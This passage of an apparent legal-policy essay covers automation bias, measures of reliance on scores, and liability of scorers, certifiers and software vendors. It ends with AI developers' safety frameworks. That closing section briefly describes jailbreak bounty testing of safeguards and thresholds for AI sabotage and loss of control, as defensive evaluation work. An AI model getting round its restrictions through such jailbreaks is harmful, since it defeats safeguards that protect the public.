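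The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. IOE's *Austria*, an employers' newsletter, reported this as confirmation that AMAS made automated decisions. That looks too strong, because the lower court then reconsidered the case and held on 1 September 2025 that AMAS did not breach the GDPR, since advisers kept full authority over the decision, as Eurofound (2025), an EU agency, reports. The court relied on the advisers' training, their express permission to correct the score, and the personal interview before every assessment. The AMS won too late to benefit, because it had already deleted the data and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

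There is a good argument for the ruling, since AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, and advisers could ask about all of these. But guidelines and training show only what advisers were supposed to do. Poland ran a similar system from 2014 to 2019, and its advisers could also formally override the classification. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (Simmons & Simmons) describes how heavy workloads, poor training and unclear instructions often kept them from doing so. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that advisers changed the computer's classification in fewer than one case in a hundred.

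### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" of automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine. Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty applies yet to hiring or credit scoring.

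Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act should not leave the duty to address automation bias with the software vendor alone. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls the workload and working conditions, which also affect how readily tired people accept what the screen shows. They therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the employer must also deal with automation bias. This reading is plausible, though Article 26 does not mention the bias. They also fear that vendors will treat their own duty as met once they have printed a warning.

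A breach would be hard to prove, because a single bad decision rarely shows bias and it may be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a vendor that promises its software will select every group at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so women are selected at 75% of the men's rate. The recruiter accepts the list as fair. This could be automation bias or a defensible judgment about a difference of one person. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, such as the time stamps on decisions.

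### Measuring how closely people follow a score

The simplest measure of how strongly people follow scores is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the score's recommendation. The override rate is the share in which the reviewer decides against it. If every score comes with a clear recommendation, the two rates add up to 100%, and a company can calculate both from ordinary logs.

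Helbing considers a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the score a sign, but not conclusive proof, that a decision is automated. A low rate is also ambiguous, because frequent overrides may mean that the reviewers are alert or that the score is poor. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions, suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, but says that a system which frequently needs correcting should not be in use.

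Psychologists often use a finer measure, the weight of advice, which requires the reviewer to make a judgment before seeing the score:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose a loan officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees a score that implies 30%, and settles on 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.75. It would be 0 if the officer had ignored the score and 1 if the officer had adopted it completely. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. Participants gave advice a weight of about 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and about 0.30 if they believed it came from other people.

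A large weight does not necessarily mean that the score changed the decision. If the bank refuses anyone above 20%, the officer who moved from 10% to 25% went from granting the loan to refusing it. With a weight of 0.4, the final estimate would have been 18%, and the applicant would have got the loan. But if the officer had started at 19%, a weight of 0.1 would have pushed the estimate over the limit. The measure also fails when the officer's first estimate equals the score's, because the formula then divides by zero.

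The most direct measure is counterfactual dependence, which is how much decisions would have differed without the score or with a different one. This comes closest to what an applicant wants to know, but it is also the hardest to obtain because the bank decides each application only once.

### Two banks with the same override rate

Suppose two banks each receive 200 applications from people with low scores, and each refuses 190 of them. Both banks then have other officers with similar training decide the same applications without seeing the scores.

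| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with the score visible | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Refused with the score hidden | 60 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Refusals due to the score | 130 | 10 |
| Share of all refusals due to the score | 68% | 5% |

The logs of the two banks look identical, but the score accounts for most of the refusals only at the first. Officers at the second would have turned down nearly all of the same people without the score, because of their incomes or debts.

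These figures assume that everyone refused without the score would also be refused with it. That may be wrong, since an officer who meant to refuse someone might approve them after seeing a score that was less bad than expected. Each bank approved only ten people with the score visible, so this can have happened to at most ten people at each bank. Even if the assumption is wrong, the score would have caused far more refusals at the first bank (between 130 and 140) than at the second (between 10 and 20).

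A bank can find this out by hiding the score in a random sample of files, without repeating every decision. If each bank hid it in 50 of the 200 files, officers at the first would refuse about 15 and officers at the second about 45. The margin of error would be roughly 13 percentage points for the first bank and 8 for the second, small enough to tell them apart. The EDPS checklist recommends a version of this test, in which organisations periodically check how staff decide without the system's support.

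If the dispute is about the score, the test should hide the score but can let officers see the old debt that lowered it. The comparison then measures the effect of the score alone. Officers who have relied on scores for years may have lost the skill of judging without them, so their decisions in the test might not match those of a bank that never bought scores.

Both banks would fit the finding behind the SCHUFA judgment, that a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

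### What experiments have found

Experimenters can supply wrong scores on purpose, which a bank can't do with real customers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists much less, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46%. The study compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

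In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI models. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, participants picked white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so participants could follow the AI without picking a weaker candidate. Recruiters might resist the recommendations more if a favoured candidate was plainly worse.

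Some participants in that experiment followed biased recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant, which is a reason to doubt assurances like the trial judge's in *Loomis*.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received correct advice from a language model on six cases. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The course did not prevent the drop in accuracy, but it may have made it smaller. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

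Other studies found no special deference to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against automation bias in a narrow sense, but it offers lawyers only limited reassurance, because a decision still depends on the advice if the official follows the computer and the expert equally closely.

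*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own assessments. How strongly people follow a score seems to vary with the task and with how easily they can spot an error, so a court should be wary of applying a figure from a mammography study to lending decisions.

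### Overriding too often, or for the wrong people

Reviewers who override a score do not always improve the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

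*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner.

People can also use their discretion unequally. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined bail in Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. Judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate level of risk. In the second Dutch experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. The effect did not appear among the civil servants, whom the researchers tested shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc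 suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more careful.

The best field evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records. A loan officer who is given a single number may not have similar information to check it against.

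A legal test that rewards overrides can therefore make decisions more arbitrary. A bank could set its staff a quota of departures from the score, which would make its refusals look more human on paper but also more arbitrary in practice. An applicant refused because of a bad override is no better off than one refused because of a bad score. The AI Act mentions excessive trust in machines but not excessive distrust, and Laux and Ruschemeier worry that vendors may design their systems to encourage too many corrections.

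### Blame without control

Adding a reviewer also changes who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish argues that the person nearest a failure protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, despite having had little control. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, had to take over without reliable speed readings.

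In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool, and that officials can then blame front-line staff for its errors. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

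Reviewers' failures may come from bad working conditions, which employers can change. The EDPS checklist includes many of these changes. An organisation can cap the number of cases per shift, rotate staff between tasks before the work becomes routine, and let them halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It can also plant errors, where this harms nobody, to see whether reviewers notice. Under the checklist, when something goes wrong, the organisation should investigate the causes rather than resort to "scapegoating".

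Some experiments support this reply. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors from automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface forced them to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. Participants disliked the interfaces that reduced this reliance most.

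Making an independent judgment first does not always improve the result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a trial with 70 doctors and a specially built AI system. The order made little difference to accuracy, which was 85% among doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% among those who gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. But if a loan officer has to write down a view before the score appears, the bank can measure how far the officer then moves toward the score.

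Employers could also ask employees for a reason when they follow the score, as Helbing suggests. Many employers would naturally ask for one only when an employee departs from the score, which makes agreeing the easier choice. Staff may give stock phrases as reasons for agreeing, but the extra work would no longer fall only on those who disagree.

Green's argument seems right about reviewers who are given only a score and ten seconds to consider it. It is less convincing for a setting like the Pennsylvania hotline, where staff had their own information and used it. An employer that wants to blame a reviewer should have to show that the reviewer's job was like that of the hotline staff.

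### What a court could infer from each measure

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate of 95% | The score may well be decisive, and the company should explain how it decides | Whether reviewers would have reached the same results alone |
| Override rate near zero over thousands of cases | Reviewers hardly ever use their authority | Whether the score was simply right |
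| Weight of advice close to 1 | Reviewers give up their own estimates when they see the score | Whether the change crossed the cut-off |
| Many more refusals with the score visible than hidden | The score determines many outcomes | Which applicants it affected |
| Reviewers accept planted errors | The review does not catch mistakes | How often real scores are wrong |
| Time stamps a few seconds apart | Nobody can have studied the files | Whether a longer review would have changed anything |

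The comparison with hidden scores is the strongest evidence, but it only describes a group. At the first bank, 68% of refusals were due to the score. A court that asks only what is more likely than not could therefore find for each of the 190 refused applicants, but it would be wrong in about 60 cases. Under the same test, all 190 at the second bank would lose, including the ten whom the score harmed. A court also needs evidence about the individual, such as a note the officer wrote before the score appeared.

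Regulators have an easier task because they can act on a pattern without knowing which of the 190 applicants would have got a loan. A data protection authority could tell the two banks apart within days by ordering both to run the test on 50 files.

Without such an order, a bank has reason not to run the test. The second bank could use its result to rebut the German presumption that a score was decisive, but the first bank's result would be evidence against it. A court could take this into account when a company describes its review procedure in detail but gives no figures on how it works. The Amsterdam judges did something similar when Uber could not show what its risk team had contributed.

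## Civil liability of those who issue scores and those who rely on them

A claimant who proves that a score decided the outcome still needs a legal basis for holding someone liable for the loss. Data protection law can provide one, and the court in Bayreuth awarded €3,000 under it. Larger claims usually rely on the law on agents, careless statements or defective products.

Heavy reliance on a score can help or hurt a claim against its issuer. A party that trusted the score completely can easily show that an error in it caused the loss, but the issuer will argue that no sensible person would have trusted one number so much. Courts and legislatures have taken both views, and much depends on whether the claimant is the one who relied on the score.

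### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

US federal discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had not adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they have traditionally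 done themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor programs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

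Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, a company that administered an employer's pensions was liable for calculations that favoured men. Under Workday's argument, that company could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

Many vendors fall outside the rule. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the program only applied it. Much recruitment software falls between the spreadsheet and what Mobley describes. A vendor whose customer sets every weight in the scoring formula looks like the spreadsheet's maker. If the vendor trains a model on the employer's past hires, the employer supplies the data but nobody there chooses the criteria, so the vendor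 is probably an agent under Lin's reasoning.

An employer cannot escape liability by delegating its hiring, so a successful claim against the vendor would make the vendor liable too, without changing the employer's liability.

The agency claim against Workday depends on delegation, so it gets stronger the more employers leave to the company's software. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. As with SCHUFA's similar claim about banks, testing this requires evidence of what the recruiters did.

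Such evidence could also affect whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for the age discrimination claims. People aged 40 and over can join by opting in if they applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and did not get a recommendation. Workday objected that its customers use the tools in different ways, but Lin thought it was enough at that early stage that all the claims raise the question of whether the recommendation system disadvantages older applicants. Workday can later ask the court to break up the group.

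On 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Applicants from other states may use California's discrimination law because they allege that the scoring and the rejections originate in Workday's Californian operations, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. A claim that the software penalises gaps in employment, which can reflect illness or disability, also survived. In both the 2024 and the 2026 rulings, the court assumed that the applicants' allegations were true and did not decide whether employers had delegated their hiring or whether the software discriminates.

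### Investors who trusted a top rating

In Australia, a scorer has had to pay people who relied on its grade. The case, *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), concerned a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a product the bank ABN Amro created in 2006. Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with a witness that it was "grotesquely complicated". Investors in effect bet on two indices that track the cost of insuring companies' debts. The bet could be up to 15 times the money invested, and losses increased it until it reached that limit. If the bet failed, investors lost about 90% of their money.

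ABN Amro hired the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate the product. To get the top grade, AAA, the product had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulated futures. ABN Amro knew this cut-off and worked out which inputs would meet it. It told S&P that the indices' average volatility had been 15%, when it was about 28%. S&P never checked the figure, although the calculation was easy. S&P also assumed that a market condition that hurt the product in the model would last for one year. If it had assumed two years, the product would not have qualified for AAA.

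S&P ran no model for the series that the councils later bought, and a senior S&P analyst wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model!" S&P treated the notes as a copy of an earlier series, even though it had already decided that the volatility figure had to rise to 25%, a level at which the notes could not have earned AAA.

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a deposit-taking institution for councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of these notes and sold about A$16 million to 13 councils. The notes failed in the financial crisis, and after October 2008 the councils got back less than 10% of their investment. Justice Jagot held S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS liable, and the Full Federal Court upheld those findings in 2014.

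*Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) recounts that S&P accepted by the time of the appeal that the rating was flawed. S&P argued that it owed the investors no duty of care because it had no contract with them and almost anyone might act on one of its ratings. The judges answered that S&P knew ABN Amro would show this rating to buyers of these particular notes, who could number at most 80.

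The councils' reliance was reasonable mainly because they had no way to check the rating. The Monash Law E-Briefing (2014) explains that they lacked the inputs and analysis behind it, and so could not "second guess" the result. According to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*, the appeal judges said that council officers "could never have asked the right questions". S&P had also authorised ABN Amro to use the rating in selling the notes, and a company that publishes a grade for investors has little ground to object when they rely on it. The judges rejected the argument that the councils were contributorily negligent, meaning partly to blame for their own loss. The AAA rating had been decisive for every council, which strengthened their claims.

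Clarke and Edwards, who practise at a commercial law firm, object that the judges never directly asked whether relying on a rating alone is reasonable. They say an investor who cannot assess the risk of default could pay an adviser or buy something else. This objection is weak against the councils because they did have an adviser, LGFS, which they had trusted for years and which was selling them the notes to rescue its own business.

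The objection is stronger against LGFS, a financial company that kept about A$26 million of the notes and lost nearly A$16 million on them. It recovered that loss from S&P and ABN Amro, and the courts found no contributory negligence by LGFS either. LGFS could not see from the rating that S&P had wrongly assumed a volatility of 15%. Perhaps it should have hired someone to test the product, but the tester would have needed to know about that assumption.

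LGFS was at fault towards its own clients, and its trust in the notes' AAA rating did not excuse it. The rating described the notes' ability to meet their financial obligations, not how easily an investor could sell them or whether they suited a council. LGFS misled the councils about resale and suitability, and did not disclose its conflict of interest. It had earlier put A$10 million of an insurer's money into similar notes, although the insurer's investment policy, which LGFS had written, prohibited them.

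A refused loan applicant could not simply copy the councils' claim, because the councils relied on the rating, whereas here the bank, not the applicant, relied on the score. *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) offers a possible model in English law. The House of Lords let a man sue a former employer whose careless reference had cost him a chance of work, and a careless score can do the same damage. But a court might hesitate to extend the duty to credit agencies, because they score millions of people they have never met, while a former employer knows the person it writes about.

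### When the relying party should have checked

Australian judges have been harder on those who relied on evaluations but could have protected themselves. In *Valcorp v Angas Securities*, lenders relied on a negligent property valuation but did not properly check whether the borrower could afford the loan. The valuer argued that the lenders should bear the whole loss because a proper check would have stopped the loan. The appeal judges divided the blame equally and halved the lenders' damages (Melbourne Property Law, 2012).

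This is compatible with *Bathurst*. The lenders could have asked the borrower for proof of income, whereas the councils could not have rerun S&P's simulations. A valuation also doesn't measure income, so having one didn't excuse the lenders from checking the borrower's income. Similarly, a bank that uses a credit score may be entitled to rely on the agency's calculation, but it still has to ask whether the applicant earns enough to repay the loan.

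CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* concludes that claims like the councils' are much harder to make when the investor is sophisticated or the product is simpler. Clarke and Edwards also doubt that an English court would follow *Bathurst*, because English judges expect sophisticated investors to judge the risk of default for themselves.

After the crisis, legislators tried to reduce reliance on ratings. Many American rules had required banks and funds to use them, and it is difficult to call an investor careless for trusting a grade that the government told it to use. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave federal agencies one year to find every such rule, and required them to replace the references to ratings with their own standards of creditworthiness. For national banks, a security is now "investment grade" if its issuer has an adequate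 capacity to meet its commitments. The bank must establish this for itself, though it may still read the ratings. Section 939A did not forbid anyone to follow a rating.

In 2013, the EU added Article 5a to its Regulation on credit rating agencies. Banks, insurers, investment funds and other financial institutions must assess credit risk themselves and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. The same reform added Article 35a, which lets investors claim damages from an agency that broke the Regulation's rules intentionally or with gross negligence. But the investor must have relied on the rating reasonably, in accordance with Article 5a or otherwise with due care.

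Under these two articles, a bank that buys a bond solely because of its AAA rating breaks one rule and probably loses its claim under the other. LGFS would have struggled to recover its own losses this way. The councils might have done better, since they were not financial institutions and could have argued that they took due care by consulting an adviser.

Clarke and Edwards prefer this approach because a decision like *Bathurst* may encourage investors to rely on ratings even more. Their concern is reasonable, but if careless investors cannot sue, as under the EU rule, careless agencies pay damages less often, and the investors with the fewest analysts are the most likely to lose their claims. Article 5a reduces this problem slightly by requiring supervisors to consider an institution's size and complexity when they check its risk assessments.

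### What a certifier owes to patients

A certificate works like a score with only two values. The French company PIP sold breast implants in Europe under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that PIP had appointed to audit its quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. It was insolvent by the time patients could sue, so they sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland instead.

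Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient with breast implants made by PIP, claimed €40,000 in Germany from the certifier TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. Once there is evidence that a device may not comply, however, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role is to protect patients, but it left the question of when a certifier must compensate them to each country's law.

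National courts then differed on the legal basis for liability. The Bundesgerichtshof's *VII ZR 151/18* (2020) held that patients cannot base a claim on the certifier's contract with the manufacturer. But the certifier can be liable to them outside contract, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020).

French appeal courts had reached "very different decisions", according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, then ruled in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) that a certifier must check the devices or the records of raw materials, or visit unannounced, if it sees warning signs. The companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), refers to an inconsistency in the quantity of gel that PIP ordered.

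On 29 January 2026, more than 15 years after the scandal broke, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay final compensation to 371 women, 341 of them British. The women's lawyer put the awards at between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to the news agency EFE. French courts had previously ordered only advance payments while doctors assessed the injuries.

The dispute was about how much checking the certificate implied. The patients' reliance on it was never much of an issue, since nobody expects a patient to test silicone. A certifier that reviews paperwork hasn't vouched for the contents of every implant, and Schmitt's argument would have made it do a large part of the manufacturer's work. But a duty that begins only with warning signs gives a certifier some reason not to look for them. A court can reduce that problem by asking what a competent auditor would have noticed,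 not only what this one did.

The same reasoning could apply to a scorer. A credit agency that often makes corrections after complaints, for example, could be obliged to investigate its data. A certificate can also protect the company that obtains it, as in proposals to limit developers' liability for certified AI models.

### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

Patients had to show that TÜV Rheinland failed in its duties. Product liability is stricter, because the manufacturer of a defective product has to pay for injuries even if it was careful. The EU's original 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product.

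Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 Product Liability Directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is outside the directive unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

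A hospital might use software that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software gives a low score to someone with clear symptoms, a doctor sends the patient home, and the patient loses a leg. Under the new directive, the patient can win damages from the software's manufacturer by proving that the product was defective and caused the injury. The doctor may well have been careless to trust the score, but that does not reduce the patient's claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer can try to recover a share of the damages from the hospital afterwards.

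The directive also makes the defect easier to prove, which matters a good deal when the patient has never seen the scoring model. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

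A manufacturer could traditionally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software updates, or a lack of updates needed for safety, within its control. The vendor of the sepsis software can therefore be liable for some defects that arise after delivery.

But the directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The Australian councils, Mobley and the borrower in the SCHUFA case could not have claimed under it. Most of the scores discussed so far led people to lose money or opportunities, so the directive will not help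 with most claims over them.

A scorer might also argue that it sells information, not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. This argument will be hard to use for a vendor that supplies sepsis software to a hospital, because the software itself is the product. It is stronger for a laboratory that runs the software on its own computers and sends the hospital only a number. But it would be odd if the patient's rights depended on which company owned the computer, so courts may hold the software's developer liable in both cases.

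The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Claimants in the EU therefore depend mostly on national law and on special rules such as the GDPR to recover financial losses caused by software.

### Disclaimers, indemnities and insolvent defendants

Scorers routinely warn customers not to rely on a score alone, but S&P's disclaimers did not protect it from liability in *Bathurst*. According to The Monash Law E-Briefing, the court found no effective disclaimer on the facts and said that a disclaimer must use unambiguous language. It is hard to see how S&P could have written an effective one, since a clear warning not to invest on the basis of the rating would have defeated ABN Amro's purpose in paying for it.

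EU law restricts disclaimers. A rating agency can limit its liability under Article 35a in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract cannot limit liability towards an injured person.

When several defendants share fault, courts must decide who bears the loss if one cannot pay. Jagot had made S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses. If LGFS had gone bankrupt, a council that lost A$900,000 could have collected only A$600,000 from the other two. According to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*, the appeal judges held that the statute did not allow this division for one of the contraventions, so each defendant owed the councils the full amount. The council could then collect all A$900,000 from S&P, which would have to pursue the others itself. Australia's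 High Court adopted the same reading of the statute in *Selig v Wealthsure* (2015).

Holding each defendant liable for the whole loss is harsh on one that contributed little to it. But S&P and ABN Amro chose to work together and could check each other's finances, while the councils had no say in who rated or built the notes. The court also ordered LGFS's insurer to cover everything LGFS owed the councils.

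Companies can also agree in advance how to divide liability between themselves, using an indemnity clause in which one party promises to reimburse the other for certain claims. If a hiring tool discriminates and the employer and the vendor are both liable to applicants for $1 million, the applicants can still collect from either. The clause affects only how the two companies split the cost. Software vendors often cap their reimbursement at about a year's fees. If the cap is $100,000, an employer that pays the applicants recovers that amount and bears the other $900,000, even if the vendor alone caused the problem.

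Contract clauses that shift liability matter especially in American discrimination cases. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable for discrimination under federal law had no right to make the unions that had agreed to the discriminatory pay contribute to what it owed. An employer that pays for a vendor's biased software may be in the same position unless its contract gives it a claim. Even then, a court may refuse to enforce a clause that shifts all of the liability. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court would not let a property company pass its whole liability for inaccessible apartment buildings to its architect, because the company would have had less reason to obey the law.

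An employer therefore shouldn't count on an indemnity to replace its own checks. It can bargain for a higher cap, but it may benefit more from a clause that gives it the vendor's test results and the right to audit the tool. With those rights, the employer can find a problem before it harms applicants. The employer will also have a harder time arguing later, as the councils did, that it had no way to second-guess the score.

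## How AI developers turn evaluation results into release decisions

An AI developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to do about the results, so unlike the Australian councils, it can rarely say that it had no way to check a result. Outsiders depend on what the developer has promised to do if a result is bad. The largest developers publish these promises in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and name the people who approve a release.

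The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic then revised the policy four times, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026.

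### From a list of threats to a written assessment

A developer must first choose which threats to test for. The second and current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For each threat, Meta's staff and outside experts work out how a catastrophe could happen and which abilities a model would need to contribute to it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. It had none for cyberattacks, so an alarming result on a hacking test could cross a threshold at Meta but not at Anthropic.

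Meta next tests the model's capabilities. It typically tests a version without safety restrictions and gives it the tools that users would have, to find out the most the model could do. Meta has no fixed set of tests. For example, once a model can program reasonably well, Meta adds tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks.

Someone then has to compare the results with a capability threshold. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model "critical", "high" or "moderate or lower". That level determines the security measures Meta needs before it can consider deployment. A bank's software can compare a score of 580 with a cutoff of 600 by itself, but Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which no test measures directly.

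Anthropic also tests its safeguards by paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks itself at least as well as all of those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounty programmes that ran from April to September. The target was clear, and missing it would have been embarrassing. But the comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons, and hundreds of bounty hunters may be a poor substitute for a government's specialists.

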